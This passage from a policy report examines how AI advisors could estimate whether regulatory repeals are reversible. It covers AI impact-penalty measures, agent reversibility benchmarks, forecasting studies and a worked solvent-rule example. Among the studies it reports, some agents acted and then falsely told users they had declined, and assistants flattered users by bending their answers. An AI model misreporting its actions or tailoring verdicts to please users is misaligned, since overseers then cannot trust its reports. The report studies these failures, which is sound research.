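Without discounting, the repeal itself incurs no penalty. It moves the world from A to B, and from B officials can restore the rule while the wetland is still intact. The penalty appears only at C, after a landowner has drained the wetland, because two of the four states are then out of reach. A check on the day of repeal therefore misses the harm. Restoring the rule afterwards completes rule recovery and leads to D, but the penalty is still 0.5 because none of the lost options have come back.

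A rollout would include later effects. Suppose a landowner will drain the wetland three years after the repeal if nobody intervenes. If each year in the rollout has 10% less weight than the one before, the repeal's penalty rises from 0 to 0.36. If the draining comes after 30 years, the penalty is only 0.02. If the weights fall by 1% a year instead, the penalty is 0.49 for draining after three years and 0.37 for draining after 30. Like the discount rate in cost-benefit analysis, this rate has nothing to do with the wetland, but it can almost remove a permanent loss from the penalty.

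The score of 0 at B has another flaw. Reachability assumes the best policy, as if one agent controlled every move and would restore the rule in time. In reality, agencies, courts, voters and landowners all affect what happens. Suppose the chance of getting from B back to A is only p. The reachability of A falls from 1 to p, and the penalty at B becomes

(1 − p) / 4

The other three terms remain zero. Reaching D from either A or B also requires officials to restore the rule, so the difficulty cancels out.

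The value of p depends on politics and time. If landowners have a 20% chance of draining the wetland each year and a later government would need four years to restore the rule, the wetland has a 41% chance of surviving until the rule returns. If the government also has only a 50% chance of restoring the rule, p is half of 41%, or about 0.2, and the penalty is also about 0.2. The penalty would be 0 if restoration were certain and immediate, and 0.25 if it were impossible. Even 0.25 is only half the penalty for a drained wetland, because landowners might leave the wetland alone even without a rule.

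### Who chooses the states and weights

The 0.5 in the table depends on how the analyst describes the world. Suppose the analyst splits "drained" into farmland, housing and warehouses, and landowners can convert any of these into another. There are now eight states instead of four. Draining the wetland still makes only two of them unreachable, so the penalty falls to 0.25 even though the damage to the wetland is the same.

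Weighting all states equally also distorts the penalty for repeated losses. With ten separate wetlands, each either intact or drained, draining one puts half of all the combinations out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Draining all ten gives a penalty of 0.999, of which the tenth wetland adds about 0.001. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but not in proportion. Attainable utility can do better if the analyst uses one reward function for each wetland, because each loss then adds 0.1 to the penalty.

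No neutral description of the world avoids these choices. Naiff and Goel recount an argument by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on early impact measures. Suppose an AI system's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, and this shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste may produce a small amount of poison rather than a larger amount of harmless oxygen.

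Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Naiff and Goel think this is easier than learning everything people value, since people who disagree about whether an event was good often agree that it was important. They propose that when people disagree about the size of an impact, the system could use the largest figure anyone gives. That protects minorities, such as the few families who fish in a marsh. But it also lets anyone raise the penalty by exaggerating, including industry groups that overstate the losses from keeping a rule. An advisor could at least make the disagreement visible by showing how the result changes under several sets of weights.

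*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and the future-tasks method both protect the agent's own options. *Be Considerate* (2021) also describes the future-tasks reward as based on the agent's own ability to complete later tasks. Measuring the agent's options is a reasonable shortcut for a robot that shares a room with people, but an AI advisor doesn't use the fisheries or air that a rule protects, so its own options are irrelevant. It would have to score the options of the people affected. Averaging those scores can hide serious losses, because a landowner's ten new ways to use a field don't make up for a neighbor's lost flood protection.

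Impact measures can miss some harm entirely. In the power plant example, if the description of a state includes only the rule and the filters, every state is reachable again once both are restored, so the penalty is 0 despite the 1,400 deaths. Impact measures score only what can still be reached from the current state, so they count past deaths only if the description of a state includes who is alive. Even then, a death would count as one lost option among many unless someone gave it special weight.

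Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values for the weight β may be very narrow. Designers usually start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but one step down may take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. An advisor can partly avoid this problem by reporting savings and lost options separately and leaving the trade-off to officials. Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask a person for guidance, which suits an advisor well.

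### What counts as doing nothing

Doing nothing is easy to define and usually safe for a robot in a quiet room, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it is neither for an agent driving a car on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) add that if doing nothing would crash the car, a stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

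The effect of inaction is just as unclear in government. A rule stays in force if nobody acts, unless it has a sunset clause. With the DEA's telehealth waiver, inaction would have restored the old requirement, so each extension was an action, and an advisor using a stepwise baseline would have had to score the same relaxation at every extension. An agency can also stop enforcing a rule without repealing it. If the baseline assumes full compliance, the advisor would then attribute harm to the repeal that was already happening before it.

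The baseline also depends on who is assumed to do nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with what it would achieve if it always handed the decision to a human. For an AI advisor, the baseline would be whatever staff would have decided without it. This comparison is right for judging the advisor but wrong for judging the repeal, because if staff would have deleted the rule anyway, the deletion would score zero however much damage it did.

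The best reply to this objection is probably to choose the baseline before calculating anything and to state it in a sentence that officials can dispute, such as "The rule stays in force, with last year's level of enforcement." That baseline isn't neutral, but critics can propose another and see how much the result changes.

### The bias toward the status quo

If keeping the rule is the baseline, keeping it always has a penalty of zero. Lindner and colleagues trace this kind of bias toward the status quo to an assumption behind impact measures that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so large changes are usually bad. They object that some side effects are good. For example, an impact penalty would discourage a chemical plant's control system from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a way to do so at no cost.

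Krakovna and colleagues (2020) defend the baseline by arguing that an agent doesn't cause the bad things that would have happened without it. This argument makes sense for a robot, which should not snatch sushi from a customer to keep it from being eaten, but it is much weaker for a government, which is responsible for the rules it keeps as well as those it repeals. The grid world with the trapped child illustrates a similar point, since the vat was worth protecting only until the child fell in.

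Extending the wetland example shows how much the score depends on the baseline. Suppose a family farm will close for good unless the owners can drain the wetland. The wetland is either intact or drained and the farm is either open or closed, which gives four states, all weighted equally. If the rule stays, the wetland survives but the farm closes. If officials repeal it, the owners drain the wetland and keep the farm open.

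| Baseline | Penalty for keeping the rule | Penalty for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with both the wetland and the farm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The future in which the rule stays | 0 | 0.25 |
| The future in which officials repeal it | 0.25 | 0 |

The facts are the same in every row, so only the baseline determines which choice looks better. Measuring from the starting state treats the two choices equally here only because no one else is changing anything. In a longer comparison, it would again attribute the effects of newcomers, droughts and scientific discoveries to officials.

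Calculating the penalty from both the future with the rule and the future without it removes the status quo's built-in advantage and makes the advisor list what each choice would destroy. In this example, one choice would destroy a wetland and the other a farm. The scores are equal, at 0.25 each, only because the example gives every state the same weight.

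## What current AI systems can judge about reversibility and policy effects

The formulas for lost options require facts such as how likely a landowner is to drain a wetland once the rule is gone. An AI advisor could supply them if it could judge which actions are reversible and predict how people will behave. Researchers have tested both abilities, but separately and mostly in other settings. They have tested judgments of reversibility in software, where they can carry out an action, try to undo it and compare the result with the original state.

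### Five classes of software action

An AI agent acts by calling tools, which are small programs that read a file, send an email or book a flight. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts these calls into five Reversibility Classes.

| Class | Effect of the call | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | It changes nothing | Yes |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Yes, but it must report afterwards |
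| R2 | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Only with permission or an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Only with permission each time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never |

A call is R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A call with several effects is classed by its worst one.

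By these definitions, nearly every repeal would be R3 or R4. Repealing even an obsolete filing requirement would be R3 because restoring it takes an outside process, and repealing the filter rule would be R4 because people would die. The scale is useful for deciding when an agent must stop and ask, but it is too coarse to rank repeals.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools in a registry they drafted with AI assistance. They rated 333 tools R0, meaning that the tools change nothing, and rated 115 of the other 203 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. 75 of those ratings matched the registry.

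The 51% match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because there was no answer key. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the comparison is partly between two sets of AI-assisted guesses. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, which together make up only 9% of the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%, but that wouldn't measure accuracy either.

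For tools that the registry rated R0 or R4, 58 of Sufi's 68 ratings matched, but only 17 of 80 did for the three classes in between. Some mismatches came from unsettled assumptions, such as whether outsiders might have noticed the change and who could reverse it. In others, the AI system's suggestion was wrong. It seems fairly easy to agree that an action is harmless or permanent, but much harder to agree on how recoverable other actions are.

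### How restoring the past can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's mistaken edit to a text file after a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file removed the mistake but also erased the colleague's edit in all four versions of the test. A more cautious program restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it did nothing here. A merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. But when both had changed the same line, the merge could not separate the edits and left them for a person to resolve.

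A database test gave a more misleading result. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then deleted the table to undo the agent's change. The database now matched its original state, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have found a perfect recovery, even though the other person's row was gone. In a similar test in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, the usual command for undoing the latest change removed a colleague's newer contribution from the current version and left the agent's mistake in place.

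Recovery also depended on details that can't be inferred from a tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In a richer editor, the text was lost in all three browsers. The researchers chose these small, artificial cases to test particular claims, so the results show that such failures happen but not how often.

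A government that restores a repealed rule word for word can harm people who have adapted to the repeal. For example, a company may have built a plant with no room for filters, or patients may have come to depend on remote doctors. The government could account for such changes by restoring the rule for new plants while giving existing ones extra time or an exemption.

Reinstating a repealed rule differs from undoing an edit to a shared file in three ways. First, the plant's owner may deserve less protection than the colleague. The plant may exist because of the repeal, and on Kaplow's argument its owner took a known risk, whereas the colleague's paragraph had nothing to do with the agent's mistake. A program can detect that two edits overlap, but people have to decide whose should survive. Second, a company may rush to build if it expects an exemption, while a colleague doesn't write faster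 because a merge might keep the new paragraph. Third, a computer can keep a complete copy of a file, but there is no such backup for a trained maintenance crew or a healthy lung.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar set of classes to argue that better planning cannot remove the burden of reversing an action. Once an agent has sent an email, even an excellent planner can only send a correction. The proof follows almost directly from how the paper defines the classes, but the practical advice is sound. People can reduce the burden by changing which actions are available, for instance by adding a way to cancel or postponing the irreversible step. A more capable AI advisor might likewise predict the damage from a repeal more accurately, but only choices such as suspending the rule before repealing it would reduce that damage.

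### Searching for a way back

POLAR is a program that looks for a way to reverse an agent's action before the agent takes it (Kang, Cho and colleagues, *POLAR*, 2026). A person first lists what each tool changes and which other tool, if any, reverses it. When the agent proposes a series of calls, POLAR works backward from the last one, looking for a step that undoes each. It also checks conditions against the current records, such as whether a booking still exists. POLAR then gives each step a score between 0 and 1.

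| Way back | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool undoes the action exactly | w |
| The action is undoable while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| None, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| None, because the action reaches someone outside the system | 0 |

Here w is the list-writer's confidence in the entry, and the loss, between 0 and 1, measures what the compensation fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.10 gives a score of 0.855, and a loss of 0.20 gives 0.76. A plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any plan that scores below 0.80.

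This formula would need changes before anyone used it on repeals. It gives the same score, 0.8, to an action that is certain to lose a fifth of its value and to one that the list-writer is 80% sure is fully reversible. Officials should respond to these differently, because more research could help only in the second case, by resolving the uncertainty. The formula also counts only the weakest step, so ten steps that each lose 10% score the same as one.

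Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, using six AI models as agents. POLAR raised the average task reward in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company, with 150 attempts at each. The largest gains, between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, came on airline tasks with the four agents that had done worst without it. Stronger agents often did worse with POLAR. The average reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop's tasks, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted.

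An obvious alternative to POLAR is to ask a language model whether a call is reversible. Kang and colleagues include a prompt for this, with REVERSIBLE and IRREVERSIBLE as the only allowed answers, but they don't use it in their main results. There they compare POLAR with a two-stage critic that reviews what the agent has done so far, using GPT-4o mini, a small and rather old model. POLAR scored higher than the critic in 8 of the 18 combinations, including all six for the airline, and lower in the other ten. The results therefore don't show how well a current model would judge reversibility if asked directly.

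The results also don't show whether searching for a way to undo an action helps. In a separate series of airline tests, Kang and colleagues let POLAR accept only exact reversals. The airline's list contains none, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would have changed anything. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Most of the gain may have come from blocking actions, and task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

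### Whether agents know when not to act

An advisor also needs to recognize when it has too little information to recommend anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single changed detail in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, an agent has to summarize the approved version of a policy document, but the file gives the version as 2024 and the official registry gives it as 2025.

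An agent passes only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Random choices would score at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59% of the others. They did worst on conflicting evidence, averaging 28%.

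The models were no more careful when a task involved changing records or sending something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the models should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they had declined.

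The 17 models did not include Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models were not reliably better at abstaining, and in two of the four model families they compared, later versions completed more tasks but abstained less well. For an advisor on repeals, overlooking conflicting evidence is a greater danger than acting too early, because the advisor doesn't delete anything itself. Its users also have to allow it to abstain, which the SweetREX spreadsheet didn't do because it had room only for YES or NO.

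### Forecasting events

Some parts of recoverability are ordinary forecasting questions, such as whether a court will uphold a repeal or whether the next government will restore the rule. AI systems are now good at these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training. The main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from their results.

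*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain, though four of them beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

By design, about half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of entrants. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. An entrant could therefore have matched the leaders on these questions by copying the price. This doesn't undermine the parity between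 people and machines, but it leaves open how well a system would do without a crowd's estimate to start from. That matters for repeals, because no prediction market covers whether power plants will scrap their filters.

AI systems did even better on ForecastBench's other questions, which come from long data series such as economic statistics. An advisor may therefore be most useful for estimating g, the probability that a rule comes back, when there are market prices, polls and a long record of similar court cases. Predicting how a repeal affects plants and people is a different task, because the forecaster has to compare what happens with what would have happened under the rule.

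### Predicting the effects of policies

Experiments can test such predictions because they measure the difference a treatment makes. GPT-4, a model from 2023, predicted 469 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans about as accurately as pooled human forecasts, though it consistently overestimated the effects' size. It also matched pooled expert forecasts on a second set of larger studies, where both were less accurate.

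The best recent evidence concerns economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models registered study plans and asked them to predict the size of each effect, with a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 of the outcome's standard deviation among the people studied, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard an effect was to predict.

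The models could have predicted this well because they had already seen the results, so Vivalt took several steps to rule that out. The models had no web access, and each predicted results that first appeared after its training data ended. Vivalt also searched for earlier talks, abstracts and news reports that might have revealed a paper's findings, and excluded the paper if any turned up. When asked to report any results they remembered, the models reported none for the papers in the sample but recognized some from the excluded papers, which suggests that the question worked. Vivalt also removed the papers whose results each model had predicted best, up to half the sample, and the models still beat the average.

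These precautions matter because even a little leakage improves a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* measured this by training two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy also saw the outcomes of questions it would later have to forecast. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that the informed copy's advantage rose steadily from about zero to 0.063 as the number of planted documents per question rose from 0 to 64. The underlying arithmetic is simple. If b is the squared error without the leak, and the leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the apparent gain is

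b × w × (2 − w)

Moving a forecast a tenth of the way to the correct value removes 19% of its squared error, and the gain is largest on hard questions, where b is large.

Vivalt did not compare the models with human experts on the same questions. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials, in which, unlike in a repeal, researchers choose in advance whom to treat, what to measure and when. The models tended to predict better when the study plan was longer, and a repeal usually has no such plan. The only 2 non-randomized papers among the 39 that Vivalt first collected examined school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food assistance, and they are the closest in the collection to regulation.

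Measuring error in standard deviations can also hide the harm that matters most in a repeal. Suppose 100,000 people normally die each year in a country of 10 million, and removing the power plants' filters kills another 200. Each person's risk of death rises by 0.002 percentage points, or 0.0002 standard deviations. If a model predicted no effect, its error would be less than a two-hundredth of Astra's median error, but it would miss all 200 additional deaths. So a low average error across hundreds of economic outcomes doesn't show that a model can predict rare, severe harm.

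*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test that is closer to a change of rules. It uses five policy changes that affected crowdsourced fact-checking on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. AI models and 12 people who knew the system received the text of each policy and up to 90 days of earlier data. They predicted whether four kinds of activity would rise, fall or stay within 20% of what a statistical model expected without the policy. A test of repeals would need the same kind of comparison. But the 40 questions are all about the same five events, and the longest prediction period ends after 90 days, before most companies would have replaced any equipment.

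### How accurate official forecasts have been

AI predictions can be useful without being perfect, since official predictions are imperfect too. US agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of major rules in advance, and researchers have occasionally checked those estimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only 3.

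The agencies did better on the cost per unit, such as the price of cleaning up a ton of pollution. For environmental and workplace safety rules, those estimates were often accurate, and the wrong ones were a mix of some too high and others too low. The agencies made larger errors about quantity, misjudging what companies would have done without the rule and expecting more companies to comply than did. When fewer companies comply, a rule costs less but also prevents less harm, so the agencies had probably overestimated the benefits too.

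In 2005 the White House budget office collected 47 rules whose cost and benefit forecasts had both been checked against results. The office counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25%. By that standard, agencies got the ratio of benefits to costs right for 11 rules, put it too high for 22 and too low for 14. In 2006 Harrington examined a larger set of rules and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, without a clear bias in the ratio. Neither set was a random sample, because researchers check the rules for which they can find data.

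Outside events cause some of the forecast errors. A trading program that cut acid rain from American power plants in the 1990s cost much less than most early forecasts, partly because an earlier government had deregulated the railroads, which made it cheap to carry low-sulfur coal from Wyoming.

Nobody seems to have compared language models' estimates with agencies' estimates for the same rules. But an advisor that relies on an agency's original estimates will repeat their errors. If the agency overestimated costs, repeal will appear to save more than it does. If it assumed that every company would comply, the advisor will overstate both the savings and the harm. The advisor also has to predict what companies will do when no rule requires anything of them, which is the question agencies have found hardest.

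### Why repeals are harder to judge

No published test appears to measure how well AI systems predict how much of the loss from a repeal can be recovered. The software tests involve actions that a researcher can undo within minutes. The policy tests cover the effect of a change, not what remains after someone reverses it. *EconCausal* (2025), for instance, tests whether models can tell if a treatment raises an outcome, lowers it, has no significant effect or has mixed effects. An AI advisor's estimate of recoverability is therefore untested, even if the same model forecasts elections as well as the best human forecasters.

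Such a test would be hard to build because few repeals are ever reversed, as the helmet laws showed. A model that guessed at random whether the recoveries in Louisiana, Calgary and New Zealand were easy or hard would get all three right one time in eight. A model's training data may also include accounts of all three. Asking it to "predict" what happened in Louisiana after 1999 mostly tests its memory, and telling it to ignore those accounts does not reliably prevent this.

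New repeals would avoid that problem, but some forecasts would take decades to check. A researcher could record a model's forecasts today for some of the 702 rules in the administration's 2026 plan. Within a year or two, the researcher could see whether companies had kept their equipment. It might take until the 2030s to learn whether the rules had returned, and nobody could check a forecast of harm from a disease with a 40-year latency before the 2060s. The early results would mostly concern the system, so a model could build up a good record on equipment and staff before anyone knew whether it could predict harm well.

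The harms that a rule prevents also leave few records. A hospital has no record of the patient who would have fallen ill without the filters. Standard methods can miss even large changes in deaths, as they did in the simulations of gun laws. Language models learn largely from text, and companies write a great deal about what rules cost them, while people who stayed healthy have nothing to report. Models may plausibly underestimate what old, successful rules are still doing as a result. This is a conjecture, and the opposite is also possible, because disasters get so much coverage in newspapers and court records that models may exaggerate the danger of removing a rule.

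A model told to find rules to cut may also lean toward cutting them. The evidence is indirect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants, now old, tended to adjust their answers to please the user, for example by judging an argument more favorably when the user claimed to like it. The agents in AgentAbstain were also better at carrying out tasks than at declining them. Neither study involved regulations, and nobody has published the error rate of the tools that agencies use to review regulations, so it is still a conjecture that models lean this way when reviewing rules.

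An agency could check whether a model's verdicts depend on its instructions more quickly than it could check the model's predictions of harm. It could give the model the same 200 sections twice, first telling it to find provisions to delete and then telling it to find protections to keep. The agency could then count how many verdicts changed, without needing to know which were right. If 60 changed, then for at least those 60 the instructions mattered more than the content of the rule.

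## A procedure for estimating recoverability before a repeal

No agency has a standard method for estimating how much of the harm from a repeal could be undone. The eight steps below combine ideas from law, economics and statistics, and nobody has tested them on a real repeal.

1. State what the rule prevents, and for whom.
2. List the alternatives, including at least keeping, amending, suspending and repealing the rule.
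3. Estimate the chance that the rule would return after a repeal, and how long that would take.
4. Estimate how many companies would change their conduct, and how long they would need to change it back.
5. Estimate the latency of the harm and the time researchers would need to detect it.
6. Estimate the residual harm as a range, with a probability for each outcome.
7. Do the same for the losses from keeping the rule.
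8. Report what evidence would change the answer.

An AI advisor could draft every step. But nobody has tested how well AI systems predict recoverability, so people should check its estimates before relying on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a rule makes 1,000 metal workshops run fume extractors over their tanks of cleaning solvent. It protects 20,000 workers from permanent nerve damage. Before the rule, each year of exposure to the solvent caused 40 cases. The manufacturer has since changed the formula, and toxicologists think there is a 50% chance that the new version is harmless. If it isn't, they expect it to do as much damage as the old one. The workshops already own the extractors, which together cost $12 million a year to run, maintain and replace.

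Officials could keep the rule, repeal it, or amend it to exempt workshops that use the solvent for less than an hour a day, which account for 30% of the cost but only 5% of the exposure. They could also suspend it for two years while requiring workshops to leave their extractors in place and testing workers for early nerve damage.

For step 3, the advisor estimates an 80% chance that neither a court nor Congress would stop the agency from restoring the rule. It also estimates a 75% chance that a later government would want to restore it once the harm was known. If these two conditions are independent, the chance that the rule returns is 60%. Restoration would take four years.

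Nobody knows how many workshops would switch off their extractors, so in step 4 the advisor treats 25% and 75% as equally likely. If 25% did, they could refit within a year. If 75% did, refitting would take three years, because suppliers and installers would have moved on to other work. Refitting every workshop would cost $20 million, and refitting only some would cost proportionately less.

For step 5, symptoms appear five years after exposure. About 100 of these workers a year develop similar nerve damage from other causes. If 25% of workshops switched off their extractors, the solvent would add 10 cases a year, and researchers would need about four years of data to distinguish them from chance variation. If 75% did, the solvent would add 30 cases a year, and one year of data would be enough. Exposure would last 14 years in the first case (5 for latency, 4 for detection, 4 for restoration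 and 1 for refitting) and 13 years in the second (5 + 1 + 4 + 3).

Step 6 combines these estimates over 20 years.

| Outcome of repealing now | Chance | Permanent cases |
|---|---|---|
| The new formula is harmless | 50% | 0 |
| Harmful, 25% of workshops switch off, the rule returns | 15% | 140 |
| Harmful, 25% switch off, the rule does not return | 10% | 200 |
| Harmful, 75% switch off, the rule returns | 15% | 390 |
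| Harmful, 75% switch off, the rule does not return | 10% | 600 |

The average is about 160 cases, but there is a 50% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of 600 cases. All of the nerve damage is residual harm, because doctors cannot repair it, but a fund could replace the workers' lost wages.

For step 7, suppose the new formula is harmless and the rule stays for 20 years. The workshops that would have switched off their extractors then spend $60 million or $180 million for no benefit and never get it back. A few of the smallest may close. Officials could stop these losses within a year or two by repealing the rule, but the advisor shouldn't assume that they would. Lee, in *Beyond APA Section 553* (2023), cites a study which found that agencies often ignored a legal duty to review old rules affecting small businesses, and rarely acted on the reviews they did. Lee also notes a more recent study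 that disputes this.

The next table compares the four choices, using averages over all the outcomes.

| Choice | Savings | Permanent cases | Chance of more than 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| Amend it | $36 million | 10 | 0% |
| Suspend it, then decide | $62 million | 34 | 5% |
| Repeal it now | $105 million | 160 | 50% |

The figures for suspension assume that the nerve tests cost $2 million and are right 90% of the time. If the tests show damage, the rule returns automatically after two years; otherwise, the agency repeals it permanently. About half of the 34 cases come from the two years of exposure, and the rest from the small chance that the tests miss real damage.

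To choose between these options, officials must decide how much they would spend to prevent one case of permanent nerve damage. Suppose the agency used $800,000 when it wrote the rule. Subtracting that amount for each case leaves suspension worth $35 million, amendment $28 million and keeping the rule zero, while immediate repeal loses $23 million. The advisor should therefore recommend suspension. It should also report that immediate repeal is best if officials set the figure below about $340,000, amendment if they set it between $1.1 million and $3.6 million, and keeping the rule if they set it higher.

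Discounting doesn't change the recommendation. At 7% a year, with each case counted when symptoms appear, suspension's lead over amendment shrinks from about $7 million to $4 million.

### Which estimates matter most

For step 8, the advisor changes one estimate at a time and recalculates the average number of cases from immediate repeal.

| Estimate | Range tried | Cases from repealing now |
|---|---|---|
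| Chance that the new formula is harmful | 20% to 80% | 64 to 255 |
| Share of workshops that switch off | 25% to 75% | 82 to 237 |
| Chance that the rule returns | 90% to 30% | 139 to 180 |
| Years needed to restore the rule | 2 to 7 | 148 to 178 |

The chance that the formula is harmful affects the result most, and is the only estimate in the table that can change the recommendation within the range tried. At $800,000 per case, officials should repeal the rule now if that chance is below 9%, and amend it if the chance is above 56%. The current estimate of 50% is close to the upper limit, so one good animal study could change the recommendation. Evidence that the nerve tests are less reliable than expected could also change it, because amendment is better than suspension if the tests are right less than 84% of the time.

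Suspension is the best option however likely the rule is to return, because even a successful restoration would end the exposure only after 13 or 14 of the 20 years. Even an excellent forecast of the court case would therefore not improve the decision. Such a forecast would help if the harm appeared within weeks and officials could restore the rule within months.

### How much analysis a repeal deserves

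Few repeals justify this much work. Molk and Rowell describe four levels of analysis, each more expensive than the last.

Rules of thumb take the least work. One is that, other things being equal, an agency should choose the policy that is easier to switch away from. Since other things rarely are equal, Molk and Rowell also suggest avoiding, by default, policies that are costly to reverse, especially those that would be permanent in practice. This default applies both to a repeal that companies will quickly build around and to a new rule that would force them to buy equipment they can't resell. Molk and Rowell warn against relying on rules of thumb when the stakes are high, but these are enough for a duplicate form or a filing requirement for a program that no longer exists.

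At the next level, the agency ranks its options by expected benefit, by how much that benefit could vary, and by how easy it would be to switch later. In the solvent example, immediate repeal has the lowest expected benefit, varies the most, and is the hardest to switch from, so the agency can rule it out. Ranking doesn't show how much expected benefit to give up for flexibility, so it can't settle the closer choice between suspension and amendment. Still, Molk and Rowell point to evidence that written assessments can change behavior even without numbers. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required company managers to assess their financial controls in writing, many companies seem to have improved those controls.

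A decision tree sets out what might happen after each choice and what officials could do next. The analyst works backward from the final outcomes to find the best first step. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis usually stops at the first decision and leaves out later changes of course. The solvent example is a small decision tree. Trees grow quickly, since five uncertain estimates with three possible values each produce 243 outcomes for every option. This level of analysis is worthwhile when a repeal could kill people or cause permanent injury and the rankings don't clearly favor one choice.

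The last level applies the formulas traders use to price financial options. The agency would need to list the possible future conditions, estimate how well each policy would perform in them, and add the cost of switching. Molk and Rowell think this is less daunting than it sounds, because a good cost-benefit analysis already requires much of the same information. But they admit that agencies struggle even to agree on a discount rate, and suggest that rough bounds on the value of flexibility would help. Traders can check their formulas against market prices, but harms such as nerve damage have no market price. For most protective rules, a decision tree with ranges that reflect the uncertainty is probably the most complex method worth using.

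An advisor reviewing 1,000 sections of regulation could apply the rules of thumb to all of them, rank the options for perhaps 100, and build decision trees for the ten or so that protect people from serious permanent harm. The danger is that the initial sorting will miss an important section, since one that looks like paperwork may be how inspectors learn where the solvent is. People should check a random sample of the sections the advisor dismissed as trivial.

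A quick calculation can also save work. In the earlier two-period example, repealing first was better than waiting only if restoring the rule would prevent more than two thirds of the later harm. That threshold depends on the example's numbers, but falling below it is a useful warning sign. The solvent rule falls below it, since restoring the rule would prevent less than half of the harm from exposure after the first symptoms appear.

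### Designs that make a repeal easier to undo

Officials can often improve recoverability by changing how they carry out a repeal.

In a **pilot**, the agency lifts the rule for some companies or places and compares them with the rest. Lee describes a pilot by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) of lifting its "uptick" rule, which limited traders' ability to bet against a stock at ever lower prices. In 2004 the SEC lifted the rule for some stocks and kept it for others. The New York Stock Exchange had opposed the change, but the results helped persuade it, and the SEC repealed the rule in 2007. In 2010 the SEC brought back a modified version, which restricts such bets after a stock has fallen more than 10% in a day. The pilot ended before the 2008 financial crisis, so it could not show what would happen without the rule in a crisis.

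Pilots can also fail in court. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit struck down an SEC pilot on stock exchange fees because the agency was imposing costs on companies to find out whether a problem existed. The court did not rule out pilots that address a problem the agency has already identified. An agency piloting a repeal should therefore say what burden it is trying to relieve.

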